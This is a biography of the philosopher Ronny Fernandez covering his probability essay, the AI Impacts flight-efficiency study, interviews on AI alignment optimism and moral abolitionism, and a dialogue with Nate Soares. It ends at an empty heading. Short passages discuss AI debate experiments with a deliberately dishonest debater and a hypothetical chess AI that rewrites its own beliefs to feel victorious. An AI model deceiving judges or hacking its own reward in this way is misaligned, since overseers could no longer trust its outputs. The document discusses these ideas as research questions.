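# Ronny Fernandez: a professional biography, from AI Impacts to Lightcone Infrastructure

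## Education and the route into AI-risk research

Ronny Fernandez trained as a philosopher and has worked on human reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how and when advanced AI may arrive, published research by Fernandez in 2019 and 2020, including a comparison of evolved and engineered flight. Fernandez later selected posts to feature on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and taught classes alongside a reading group.

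The forum came into the story a decade before the research did. Its founding texts are the Sequences, a long run of essays on reasoning by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of its members also care about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The dated points of the career up to 2021 are few:

- **2009:** Fernandez finds LessWrong and starts posting there.
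- **September to November 2011:** Fernandez publishes at least three posts on the forum, the longest-discussed of them about the philosophy of probability.
- **2019–2020:** AI Impacts publishes Fernandez's research.
- **March 2021:** Clearer Thinking's *Moral Discourse and the Value of Philosophy* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces Fernandez as a philosophy PhD student at Rutgers University.

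### First years on LessWrong

Much later, in an undated LessWrong comment advising another user, Fernandez described arriving on the forum in 2009. People there downvoted Fernandez a lot and conveyed, in Fernandez's paraphrase, that "your comments and posts kinda suck". They recommended, though not in so many words, reading the Sequences closely and fairly reverently. Fernandez did so and thinks it basically worked. The reading passed on the tastes and habits of thought that had first made the forum attractive, and a better sense of how to live by them.

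Fernandez also writes of having "accidentally killed some parts of the animal that I am" through the exercise, and of becoming less kind, in some ways, to people who were very different. In the comment, Fernandez still favours the exercise but grants that the other user could reasonably decline it.

Fernandez has recommended the Sequences elsewhere. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, an account in Fernandez's name commented on a crime that had reflected badly on the movement. The commenter urged more effective altruists to read the part of the Sequences on ethical injunctions, which are rules a person keeps even when a clever argument seems to justify breaking them. The commenter conceded that no ethical system will stop all of its most loyal followers from doing terrible things, but said that some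 systems do better than others.

The story of 2009 is a recollection by someone recommending the method, but the forum's archive partly supports it. LessWrong shows the balance of readers' upvotes and downvotes on each post as points. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, Fernandez's "Can't Pursue the Art for its Own Sake? Really?" (20 September 2011) has −2 points and 14 comments, and "Naming the Highest Virtue of Epistemic Rationality" (24 October 2011) has −4 points from 14 votes. Fernandez's posts were therefore still being received poorly two years after the advice, whether or not Fernandez had done the close reading by then.

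The third post, *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism*, went up on 26 November 2011 and did much better. It has 32 points and 107 comments. Only two of the fifty posts that GreaterWrong lists for 22 to 27 November drew more comments. Other users knew the author as "potato" at the time.

### What the 2011 post argued

The post discusses the old question of what a statement such as "the probability of heads is one half" is about. Frequentists hold that a probability is the frequency with which something happens over many trials. Subjective Bayesians hold that it is a degree of belief, which a rational person revises as evidence comes in. Fernandez thought both camps were misusing the word "is".

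The argument begins with an example from physics. Anyone can check that density times volume equals mass, because all three can be measured separately. The claim that probability equals frequency can't be checked this way, because there is no separate measurement of the probability to compare with the frequency. Fernandez saw the same problem in the Bayesian version of the claim.

The alternative on offer was formalism, the view that mathematics consists of rules for deriving strings of symbols from other strings. On this view there is probability theory, and there are the things it models, and no further thing called probability. A theory models something when all its theorems come out true once they are read as statements about that thing. The standard axioms of probability ask for little:

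- no value is negative;
- the values of all the possibilities together come to 1;
- the value of "A or B" is the value of A plus the value of B, when A and B cannot both happen.

Shares of a bag of balls obey these rules, and so do shares of the volume of a box. If one ball in a hundred is white, the white share is 1/100, and it rises to 1/99 if someone removes a ball of another colour.

Rational degrees of belief are the harder case, and for these the post relies on Dutch-book arguments, which show that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be exposed to a certain loss. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that a coin will land heads and also 60 per cent sure that it will land tails. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar on tails. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay back one dollar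 whichever way the coin lands. Fernandez thought such arguments gave an intuitive grasp of the link between belief and probability, and said that there was still work to do on it.

The axioms of probability also fit volume, but nobody is tempted to say that probability *is* volume, as people do of frequency and belief. Fernandez argued that the two sides really disagree about statistical method, that is, how to handle uncertainty, but present this as a disagreement about what probability is.

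In a story that illustrates the point, a bartender says he has a biased coin and asks two customers, a frequentist and a Bayesian, for the probability of heads on the first flip. The frequentist replies that a biased coin by definition does not come up heads half the time, so the probability is some unknown number other than 50 per cent. The Bayesian replies that nothing known about the coin favours heads over tails, so the probability is exactly 50 per cent. Fernandez held that both are right. The frequentist has answered how often heads would come up in an endless run of flips, and the Bayesian has answered how strongly to expect heads now.

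The post takes its method from the Sequences. In one of those essays, Yudkowsky describes two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one is there, and shows that one means vibrations in the air while the other means the experience of hearing. Fernandez analyzed the word "probability" in the same way to criticize another Yudkowsky essay, which defends the view that probabilities are in the mind. This fits the account of him as a close reader of the Sequences fairly well, but complicates the claim that he revered them. On the practical question, though, Fernandez still agreed with Yudkowsky, calling Bayesianism "the stronger magic" and the only contender for a perfect method of inference.

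One reader thought the post only proposed writing "models" where others write "is", with the sole effect of making frequentism look better. The same reader argued that a definition can be worth having even if it is only a convention. English already has the word "frequency", the reader said, so keeping "probability" for belief loses nothing and prevents confusion. Another commenter added that most people learn the word "probability" from examples of likely and unlikely things, and so already use it for degrees of belief. A frequentist who defines it as frequency may therefore slip back into the everyday sense during an argument.

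Fernandez's best reply was a thought experiment in which ideally rational belief turned out not to follow the probability axioms. People would then conclude that rational belief was not like probability, rather than that the axioms had misdescribed probability and needed repair. If that is how people use the word "probability", its meaning comes from the mathematics, and belief is one of the things the mathematics happens to fit. The reply works well against anyone who treats "probability is degree of belief" as a discovery, but less well against the reader who offered it as a convention, since people may choose conventions for their usefulness.

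A commenter who worked with people solving statistical problems separately objected that interpreting probability and choosing a method of inference are different debates, and that the frequentists met in practice were mostly reasonable. Bayesian methods also have practical difficulties, since someone has to specify the starting beliefs and the calculations are often too heavy to carry out. Despite its talk of magic and perfection, the post addresses neither difficulty.

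Fernandez also slips near the end by writing that frequency models degree of belief. The long-run frequency of heads and the rational expectation of heads obey the same axioms, but in the bar story they are different numbers, so knowing one does not always give the other.

### Philosophy at Rutgers

By March 2021, Fernandez was studying this kind of question formally. The biography accompanying the Clearer Thinking episode describes Fernandez as a high school dropout and a philosophy PhD student at Rutgers, with interests in formal epistemology, human rationality and AI alignment. Formal epistemology is the study of knowledge and belief with mathematical tools, mainly probability theory and logic, and the 2011 post is an amateur work in this field. The biography also mentions a blog, Figuring Figuring. It lists no undergraduate degree or starting date at Rutgers, and it is unclear whether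 Fernandez finished the doctorate.

In the interview, Fernandez was fond of academic philosophy but wary of its effect on people. The professors at Rutgers seemed to Fernandez to be sincerely trying to find things out. Fernandez particularly praised people working on the foundations of physics and philosophers of language, the latter because they look at data and build formal models. But Fernandez thought the profession rewards surprising conclusions. By the field's customs, a philosopher who gives a thesis a 10 per cent chance of being true has enough reason to write a paper defending it, and Fernandez would not have been surprised to learn that many philosophers give their own papers' theses a lower chance than that.

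Fernandez saw something noble in focusing on an argument's strength regardless of its conclusion, but suggested that the real reason for the custom is probably that it makes papers easier to publish. Fernandez thought graduate training makes people very good at arguing for any position, but was not sure it makes them better at working out which position is right. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked why anyone should study philosophy, Fernandez said that it is fun, and that most people would do better to study economics first.

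### Debate experiments and a project on disagreement

That worry has a direct counterpart in AI alignment, which Fernandez had encountered as a subject in OpenAI's experiments on a proposal called debate. In debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then argue, and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that judges who see only a small part of the exchange, near its end, will find the right answer more often than they would alone. If so, people could check the work of systems that know more than they do.

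Fernandez described being the reader in an early one of these experiments. The puzzle was about where the waterline ends up after ice melts in tubs of water. Fernandez assigned probabilities to the possible answers, read a debate about them, assigned probabilities again, and was persuaded of the wrong answer. This was embarrassing, and it raised the question of how often other debates had also misled their readers.

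Later Fernandez played the dishonest debater, defending a false answer to a mathematical problem as confusingly as he could. Sometimes this went well, but the judges could still work out the right answer. They also did well on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors to find a prize, the host opens another door that he knows is empty, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is right only one time in three, but most people reject this answer. According to Fernandez, the judges knew no probability theory and had never seen the problem before.

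Greenberg was less impressed. He said some styles of argument persuade people without having much to do with the truth, and a car salesman might have fooled the judges where a philosopher could not. Fernandez conceded that this could be right. The account relies on one participant's memories and includes no count of wins and losses. Also, one honest-minded person's failure to mislead a judge is weak evidence about an AI system trained to win.

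Fernandez nonetheless suggested that philosophy might resemble a very long debate of this kind. Philosophers have been answering one another for two thousand years, and it may be easier to judge their current arguments than to start on the question afresh. Greenberg replied that judging them is still not easy, and Fernandez agreed.

The experiments also led Fernandez to spend several months on a project to measure how well people disagree, meaning whether both sides end up more confident of the truth than before. Participants would first say which answer to a puzzle they thought most likely. The organiser would pair people who had chosen differently, let them talk, and ask them again. Repeating this with a training course, a moderator or a set of conversation rules would show whether any of these helped. Fernandez said that people working on AI alignment were among those who could benefit.

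A friend warned that better disagreement would also help people with bad aims. Fernandez found the arguments persuasive but eventually decided that the benefits were larger. The project stopped because of burnout. By the time of the interview, most of the infrastructure was in place, and Fernandez offered it to any listener who wanted to continue the work, alone or together.

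## Research at AI Impacts, 2019–2020

Fernandez is named on two pieces of work at AI Impacts, a long comparison of animals and aircraft and an interview about why AI might turn out well. In a list of its output for the year, AI Impacts (2020) named Fernandez as primary author of the comparison, which it counted among six major projects. It credited the interview project to Asya Bergal and Robert Long, although Fernandez asked many of the questions in one conversation. The list does not include job titles, and it is unclear when Fernandez joined or left AI Impacts.

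### Engineers and evolution on the same problems

Evolution has produced intelligent minds, and engineers are trying to build them. In *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, AI Impacts (2019) announced a plan in late December to study some of the many other problems that both evolution and engineers have solved, such as flight, in case engineers' record on them held clues about artificial minds.

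The plan listed 32 candidates, from flying, jumping and pumping blood to liver function and storing energy. For each, the researchers would look for the best evolved and engineered solutions they could readily find, and try to follow the engineers' results over time. They wanted to know:

- how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's performance, to match it and to double it;
- what the curve of engineers' progress looked like around the point where they drew level;
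- how much energy or mass the first machines to draw level needed, compared with evolution's best designs;
- how long engineers then took to find something more efficient;
- how closely the first successful machines resembled the evolved design.

The more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly AI Impacts would expect AI to fit the same pattern. For example, if engineers usually matched evolution's abilities first with inefficient machines and matched its efficiency decades later, that would be a reason to expect the first AI with human abilities to use far more energy than a brain.

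The project covered only one of the many problems such an argument requires. The AI Impacts wiki has a page for each of twelve flyers and a main page comparing them, but no pages for the other problems on the list.

### How the flight study worked

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines. Fernandez scored each in two ways. The distance score is how far the flyer travels per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule. The mass-distance score, in kilogram-metres per joule, is the distance score multiplied by the flyer's mass in kilograms and divided by 1,000 to convert from kilojoules to joules.

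For example, according to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020), the plane burns 10.77 kg of fuel per kilometre, and aviation fuel holds about 44 megajoules per kilogram. The plane therefore uses 474 megajoules per kilometre, or travels 0.0021 metres per kilojoule. It weighs 183,523 kg empty and up to 396,893 kg at take-off. Multiplying the distance per kilojoule by each mass and dividing by 1,000 gives a mass-distance score between 0.39 and 0.83.

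Fernandez chose the flyers informally. The study began with the 747 and two animals known for flying long distances with very different bodies, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. The animals' mass-distance scores were surprisingly close to the plane's, so Fernandez looked for machines that used less fuel. These were the paramotor, a paraglider whose pilot wears a motor and propeller; the MacCready Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel; and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline. The study also included several more planes "for reasons that are now obscure". Fernandez wanted to include microdrones but found no data on them.

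When inputs were uncertain, Fernandez generally calculated a low estimate from the most pessimistic values and a high estimate from the most optimistic ones. For example, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* gives a low estimate of 108 metres per joule, on the assumptions that the butterfly flaps half the time, always in the most tiring way, and that gliding uses twice as much energy as resting. The high estimate is 595 metres per joule, on the assumption that the butterfly soars for about four fifths of the distance.

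| Flyer | Distance score (m/kJ) | Mass-distance score (kg⋅m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 2–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Paramotor | 0.36 | 0.058–0.10 |
| Wright Model B | 0.10–0.21 | 0.036–0.12 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.080–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.073–0.092 | 0.25–0.50 |
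| Vickers Vimy | 0.025–0.05 | 0.081–0.25 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.0078 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

### What the scores show

Measured only by distance per kilojoule, both animals are more efficient than every machine. The butterfly flies 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per kilojoule as the Spirit of Butts' Farm, the best of the machines.

Most of that lead comes from the butterfly's small size. For equally good wings, drag in level flight is proportional to weight. If two flyers also have equally good engines, the one that weighs twice as much uses twice as much energy per metre, so its distance score is half as high but its mass-distance score is the same. The study's figures imply a butterfly of about 0.6 grams, several hundred million times lighter than a loaded 747, so it would score higher on distance even with rather poor wings.

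When mass is counted, the butterfly falls behind the Gossamer Albatross, the Mustang, the A320 and the 747, whose middle estimates are all above its 0.21. The 747's lowest estimate is even above the butterfly's highest.

The albatross still comes first, by about 3.6 times on the middle estimates. Comparing its low estimate with the 747's high one gives a lead of 1.7 times, and comparing its high estimate with the 747's low one gives 7.7 times. AI Impacts rounded this range to 2 to 8 times.

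The albatross's lead over the 747 was twice as large in an earlier version of the figures. In November 2020 AI Impacts listed the bird at 481 metres per kilojoule and 2.8 to 6.1 kilogram-metres per joule, which put it 3.4 to 16 times ahead of the 747. By 25 November Fernandez had put the distance score at 240 metres per kilojoule, the figure still on the wiki.

The calculation in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) supports the lower number. A flying albatross uses about 0.050 kilojoules per second and covers 12 metres per second on average. Dividing the speed by the energy gives 240 metres per kilojoule. The page also mentions a top ground speed of about 24 metres per second, which would give 481, so the earlier version probably combined a top speed with an average energy cost. Fernandez says on the current page that only average energy data were available,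 and that favourable winds contributed a lot to the fastest flights.

The corrected figure also omits the energy that albatrosses draw from the wind by soaring. The study counts only the energy that the bird itself expends, while fuel powers nearly all of the 747's flight. Some of the albatross's lead therefore comes from the wind, and the study doesn't estimate how much.

The table also gives a rough answer to one of the plan's questions, how fast engineers catch up. The middle mass-distance estimates are 0.042 for the Wright Flyer, 0.078 for the Model B, 0.17 for the Vimy, 0.38 for the Mustang and 0.61 for the 747. The estimates rise about fifteenfold in some eighty years, but the 747's is still less than a third of the albatross's 2.2. These planes were not chosen as the most efficient of their day, so the real curve may look different.

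### How much the comparison can support

In January 2020, a reader with experience of copying designs from nature raised a difficulty in a comment on AI Impacts' plan. The reader argued that living things have to assemble and reproduce themselves from organic materials, at ordinary temperatures, with whatever food they can collect. Evolution also favours survival and reproduction over any single kind of performance, so few organisms will be the best possible at a given task. The reader added that biology tends to do best on efficiency, because resources are scarce almost everywhere.

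That last remark matters for the flight study, which measured only efficiency, where animals were most likely to outperform aircraft. A comparison of top speed or cargo would have favoured the aircraft. For AI, knowing when machines will match people's abilities is at least as important as knowing how much electricity they will need to do it.

Fernandez accepted part of the objection. AI Impacts called the results "weak evidence" about the best that engineers or evolution could achieve, because there were only eleven flyers and none was built or evolved purely for either score. The paramotor was competing for a paramotor record, and an albatross's body has many functions besides flying. AI Impacts thought either engineers or evolution might do far better if these scores were the direct goal.

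The study does include one argument in the other direction. The distance scores differ by a factor of more than a hundred million, but the middle mass-distance scores differ by a factor of only about fifty. Fernandez took this as some evidence of a natural band of performance that would be hard to escape. Physics gives this idea some support. After accounting for mass, the remaining differences come mainly from the quality of the wings and the efficiency of the engine or muscles, which vary much less than weight does.

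A later wiki entry, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), seems to fall outside this range. It lists the solar-powered drone at 1,490 metres per kilojoule and 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule. This would put the drone far ahead of the albatross on both measures, though still well behind the butterfly on distance per kilojoule.

The calculation is hard to accept because it divides the 56,000 km the drone flew in 26 days by the energy in one full battery, although the sun recharged the battery along the way. Allowing one full charge per day would cut the scores to about 57 and 4.3, before counting any sunlight that drove the motors directly. At those scores, the drone would be roughly level with the albatross on mass-distance and behind it on distance. If sunlight isn't counted, as wind wasn't for the albatross, a solar plane uses almost no energy and its score has no upper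 limit. The measure works poorly for anything that collects energy as it flies.

AI Impacts now marks the 2020 text of the study as out of date and sends readers to its wiki. The last edit to the wiki's main page on the comparison was on 2 November 2022, less than two weeks after the drone's page went up.

### The interview with Paul Christiano

On 13 August 2019, Bergal, Long and Fernandez interviewed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then on OpenAI's safety team, for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) described the interview as part of a project on optimism about AI. Much of the discussion was about why Christiano was more hopeful than people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considered the alignment problem extremely hard.

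Early on, Christiano put the danger from alignment at "10% doominess". When Fernandez asked what he meant, Christiano said that failing to align AI makes the future 10 per cent worse on average across the ways things might go. He said he had made the number up. He still thought the work well worth doing, because a good research effort might halve the loss, and one more person might contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future.

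His case for optimism started from the idea that few things could destroy much of the future's value. If a hundred separate threats each removed a tenth of it, less than a hundredth of one per cent would remain. People will also presumably try to build AI that does what they want. Given this starting point, he thought the arguments for doom were too weak to justify high confidence. For example, safe AI may be a small fraction of all possible programs, but so is tax software, which programmers still manage to write.

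Christiano also saw several "saving throws", or last chances to escape harm. There may be no serious problem. If there is one, people may cope with it as they go, solve it on paper beforehand, or decide not to build the dangerous systems. He put the chance of solving it on paper at one in three or higher. He conceded that these chances are linked, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous systems.

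Some readers found the argument from few threats less convincing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom AI Impacts also interviewed, summarised the conversation in his Alignment Newsletter. In the comments on a repost, one reader imagined ten death stars waiting to attack the Earth. Each could remove 90 per cent of the future's expected value, and a little would still remain. The objection is a good one, because Christiano's arithmetic shows that many large threats would leave a poor future but can't rule that future out.

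### Fernandez's questions

Fernandez mostly tried to find out whether Christiano and MIRI really disagreed or were using words differently, as the 2011 post on probability had done with frequentists and Bayesians. Christiano thought the difference was partly that MIRI had a broader idea of what solving alignment involves. When Fernandez asked whether the two sides were talking about the same problem, Christiano said they mostly were, but that MIRI also worried about what happens when an AI builds another AI. If the second AI turned out badly, Christiano considered that the first AI's fault.

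Fernandez was not sure why he had put this in terms of fault. Christiano then gave practical reasons. The first AI would be smarter than today's researchers and would have its own chance to solve the problem, so their work was less likely to make the difference. He also said it helps to carve out a problem that one can hope to finish. He aimed to leave the next generation of intelligences in about as good a position as people are in now.

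Fernandez next asked whether both sides would agree on which AI systems were aligned if they knew exactly how each system behaved. Christiano thought they probably would, but he objected strongly to defining an aligned AI as one that produces good outcomes, which he said was MIRI's definition. He defined it as an AI that is *trying* to do what people want, even though it might still make a mistake in designing a nuclear reactor.

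Fernandez also asked what would change if "prosaic AGI", meaning human-level AI built with methods like today's, proved nearly impossible to align. Christiano said he would be much more worried, though perhaps still less than MIRI, because people might choose not to build it. A lot would depend on whether the evidence could convince others.

Fernandez asked Christiano why the ability to explain the danger mattered so much. Christiano answered that nobody wants to build an AI that will turn on them, so a clear proof that trial and error will fail gives people a reason to stop. MIRI thought the case was already strong, so it read the general lack of concern as a sign that people can't be persuaded. Christiano thought the case was still weak, so he saw the lack of concern as little evidence of how people would respond to a better one.

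His position depends on the better evidence arriving in time. A discontinuity, a sudden jump in a technology's performance far above its earlier trend, could prevent that, because there might be no weaker system to learn from first. According to the Alignment Newsletter, all four optimists whose interviews it covered thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. Shah estimated a chance of around 90 per cent that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. If progress were discontinuous, however, he put the chance of doom at 70 per cent, with much less confidence.

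AI Impacts had a separate project on such jumps, which it credited to Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa, Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. The project had pages on subjects from bridge spans to chess programs. The plan to compare engineers with evolution included a related question about the shape of the curve as machines catch up, but the flight study did not address it.

In the interview, Christiano also addressed a point MIRI often made, that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans ended up with goals of their own. He compared AI development to deliberate breeding instead, and thought people could probably breed an animal slightly smarter than themselves that was also friendly and docile. He said MIRI's reply was that the friendliness might not survive a radical increase in intelligence. Christiano thought it wouldn't have to, because each generation could help breed the next in small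 steps, but neither side had persuaded the other.

Christiano also argued that failing to solve alignment so far was weak evidence that it was hard, because clean algorithmic problems are usually either impossible or solvable within about a decade of work. Shah agreed about clean problems but doubted that alignment was one, since nobody could state it without using vague ideas such as "trying to do something".

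Towards the end, Fernandez asked Christiano for examples of people who understood all of MIRI's arguments and still expected the problems to be fixable as they came up. Christiano had no good examples and said that most people found MIRI's view "kind of incomprehensible". Fernandez later questioned MIRI's Nate Soares in a published dialogue.

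## Arguments about values, human and artificial

Christiano's definition of an aligned AI depends on what people want. In March 2021, on Clearer Thinking, Fernandez and Spencer Greenberg discussed what people can want. They started with normative hedonism, the view that only experiences matter. Fernandez thought a person could consistently care about nothing but experiences, and he did not call the view wrong. He thought the mistake was to argue that nobody can or should care about anything else.

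### The dying painter

Fernandez's main example is a painter with a terminal illness, whose wife promises to put the paintings in galleries or at least online. After the painter dies, she burns them. The painter never finds out and has no later experiences that the fire could spoil. Fernandez would still care, while alive, about this happening after death. The painter therefore cares about an event in the world, not about anything the painter will feel.

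A hedonist could reply that the fire harms nobody, since the painter no longer exists. That may be true, but the example is about what a living person can coherently want, and the painter's wish is about the paintings. The hedonist needs a further argument to call that wish a mistake.

Greenberg asked whether this was a point about psychology or philosophy. Fernandez thought it was philosophy, and compared the hedonist's error to saying that unicorns exist because the idea of a unicorn exists. He said that people who look at a table see the table, and that to see an experience they would have to open someone's skull and look at the brain. Greenberg answered that people only ever experience a simulation that the brain makes, and that even the idea of a reality outside it may be part of the simulation. Both can be right, because people may need a mental model to think about a table and still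 be thinking about the table itself.

Greenberg's own example was a pill that makes parents believe their children love them. He expected most parents to find it very unsatisfying, because they want the love itself. The pill reminded Fernandez of an older thought experiment about a simulator that offers a perfectly good life and makes its users forget they chose it. Many people had told him they would happily go in. He wondered whether they would also agree to believe, from then on, that they were rich when they weren't, which seemed harder to accept.

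They also discussed the claim that everyone is selfish because everyone acts on their own preferences. Greenberg's counterexample was a protester who sets himself on fire for a cause. Fernandez said that if "selfish" only means acting on one's preferences, the claim is close to true by definition. But someone whose preferences are mostly about other people is still selfless in the ordinary sense.

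### The chess machine

Fernandez then imagined building a very strong chess computer that can rewrite its own code. If the designer makes it content whenever it believes it has won a trillion games in a row, it will edit itself to believe that, and it will be a bad chess player. To get a good one, the designer has to make it care about winning, which Fernandez thought looked very difficult.

Fernandez offered a possible argument for the other side. If AI experts found no good formal way to express caring about the world as opposed to caring about one's model of it, Fernandez would find that fairly convincing evidence for something that "rhymes with" the view that one can only care about experiences.

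The concession may be too generous. A machine could judge each plan by how many games it would really win if it carried the plan out. Editing its beliefs would win no games, so the edit would be worthless by its present goal. Giving the machine that goal is hard, because a designer can only reward it based on some record or sensor, and the machine may come to care about the record instead. That is a serious engineering problem, but it does not show that caring about the world is incoherent, since people who would refuse Greenberg's pill seem to do it.

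### Wanting to want

Greenberg said that some effective altruists who are convinced by utilitarianism mistakenly say they care only about everyone's total well-being, when they also care about being liked and about their own pleasure. Fernandez replied that people don't choose what they care about, and sometimes don't know what it is, but can choose what they *endorse* caring about. For example, a smoker may like smoking without endorsing it.

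Asked to explain the word, Fernandez improvised a definition using levels of wanting:

- at the bottom level, a person wants something;
- at the next level, they want to want it;
- at the level after that, they want to want to want it, and so on without end.

By Fernandez's definition, a person endorses something if they want it at some level and at every level above. Someone who doesn't want it at the first five levels can still endorse it if they want it from the sixth level up. Fernandez admitted making up this definition on the spot and said philosophers probably use the word in several ways.

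The definition works for the smoker, who wants to smoke but does not want to want to. But it requires wants at every level, and few people have any at even the sixth. It also fits badly with the claim that endorsement is a choice. If endorsing something consists of having these wants, and people don't choose their wants, it is unclear how they choose what to endorse.

### Giving up moral talk

Fernandez was "a pretty convinced moral abolitionist, for at least a lot of people". Moral abolitionism is the view that people should give up talk of moral right, wrong and obligation. The argument starts from the difference between reporting an attitude and making a moral claim. It would be odd to answer "I disagree" to someone who says they dislike killing babies, but disagreement makes sense if they say that killing babies is *wrong*, and then only one side can be right. Moral claims seem to be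 about a property that makes an act worth avoiding regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Fernandez thought it very unlikely that the world contains such a property.

Greenberg suggested that moral statements might be commands or expressions of feeling. If they express feeling, "killing babies is wrong" means something like "boo, baby killing". Fernandez answered that a boo can't be true or false, while people argue about morality as if one side were right. A crude test would be to ask people whether the two phrases mean the same thing, and both men expected most people to say no.

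Greenberg then asked whether they were discussing what speakers mean or something else. Fernandez separated the empirical question of what people mean from the question of whether the world makes what they mean true. The proposed survey would help only with the first. On the second, Fernandez offered little in the interview beyond his sense that such a property is implausible and that nothing could settle a moral dispute.

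Fernandez gave two reasons for people to stop making moral claims if such claims are never true. One is that moral talk gets in the way of moral trade, in which people with different values each do something for the other's cause. Someone who cares about the poor and someone who cares about animals could both gain from a deal, but if each thinks the other is making a mistake, they are more likely to keep arguing or to fight.

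The other reason is that moral talk distracts people from what they care about. Fernandez had seen people give up honesty, or ask others to tell them pleasant falsehoods, because they thought they were allowed to value only experiences.

Greenberg already handled some conflicts without calling anyone wrong. If a religious person wants to punish the impure, Greenberg opposes it because he thinks it causes needless suffering. If the same person wants more prayer, Greenberg has no objection, so the two could make a deal. He thought no deal was possible when values conflicted directly. Fernandez agreed that people with exactly opposite values can't trade over the thing they disagree about, but said they may still trade across subjects. For example, Fernandez would accept regular punishment for impurity if the other person became a vegetarian.

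Greenberg also described a real case in which a friend offered, for his birthday, to avoid foods he considered unethical if he ate some of them. He accepted, and she gave up twice as much as he ate. The case supports moral trade but does little to support abolitionism, because Greenberg still thought the food unethical when he made the trade, which shows that people can bargain without first agreeing that nobody is right.

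Fernandez also gave a good reason for keeping moral talk. People who think there is a fact about what is good can keep trying to persuade each other, whereas people who say only "I like the Sun God" and "I don't" can only fight or trade. Morality may also have helped people resist temptation. Most animals will give up a large benefit later for a small one now, so the threat of future punishment deters them poorly, but a voice in the head that says "you're bad if you do that" is an immediate punishment.

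If moral talk does all this, abolishing it could be harmful. Fernandez was unsure what to do and suggested that nearly everyone might keep using it while a small group practised moral trade instead.

### Intuitions and progress

Greenberg asked whether philosophy makes progress, given that philosophers still discuss questions from two thousand years ago. Fernandez said it does, mostly by adding arguments and distinctions that later writers can't ignore. Philosophers also discover which assumptions conflict. If A and B conflict, philosophers may still disagree about each of them, but nobody can reasonably hold both. Greenberg agreed that this shifts the probabilities, since it eliminates some combinations of views.

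He also cited a survey of professional philosophers in which 39 per cent leaned towards the view that abstract objects exist and 38 per cent leaned against it. Fernandez guessed that many respondents to such questions meant different things by the same words. The 2011 post on probability had explained that dispute in a similar way.

Fernandez tried to keep intuition out of philosophical work and distrusted thought experiments that depend on it. In one, a colour-blind scientist knows every physical fact about colour and then sees red for the first time. Most people feel that she learns something new, but Fernandez did not think this feeling was good evidence about the nature of experience.

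The dying painter is also a thought experiment, and Fernandez partly relied on a personal reaction to it. But caring about the burned paintings is direct evidence that people can care about such things, whereas a feeling about the scientist is at best indirect evidence about what colour experience is.

The interview ended with a discussion of how to make people wiser. Greenberg feared that humanity was gaining power faster than wisdom. Fernandez liked this way of putting it but doubted that raising everyone's IQ by a standard deviation would make the world safer. It would do harm if people got much better at building nuclear weapons and AI systems without getting better at deciding when to use them. Fernandez hoped that work like the disagreement project would keep obvious dangers from becoming political fights. One example, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Huemer, was a faction denying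 the existence of a meteor three years from hitting the Earth.

### The dialogue with Nate Soares

The chess machine's problem came up again in a chat log that LessWrong published in December 2023, in which Fernandez and Soares discussed what kinds of minds machine learning is likely to produce. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had been arguing that AI would be fairly easy to control. Someone suggested that Fernandez might understand their case well enough to translate it for Soares, who then invited Fernandez to talk.

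Much of the conversation was about "alignment by default". In the strongest sense, this means training a model to do well at some task, without trying to align it, and finding that it is aligned anyway. Fernandez had once put the odds of this at about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and still thought such a figure defensible for a search through ordinary computer programs. Soares understood the reasoning as a counting argument. If describing human values takes 10,000 yes-or-no choices, a program picked at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting them all right.

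Machine learning, however, adjusts a model in small steps until it does well on its training data, rather than picking programs at random, and it reaches some kinds of model much more easily than others. Soares wanted to know whether Fernandez thought this made a large difference. He could see many ways for a model to do well in training, and guessed that at least 33 "knobs" with ten settings each would all have to be right before an AI did something valuable with the stars. That makes at least 10³³ combinations, or roughly 2¹¹⁰.

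Soares also thought the figure of 10,000 choices measured the wrong thing, because the relevant quantity is how much more one has to specify once the training data is available. Describing French from nothing takes a dictionary and a grammar, but someone with a French library can say "the language of these books". Human values might be similarly easy to pick out from a large record of human behaviour, but Soares thought many other targets would fit the record as well.

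The dialogue compares this with flight, where an argument that every flying machine must flap its wings would not have constrained the design of aeroplanes. The comparison fits Fernandez's study of flight, since birds and aircraft can reach similar efficiency through very different mechanisms.

### Objections to the counting argument

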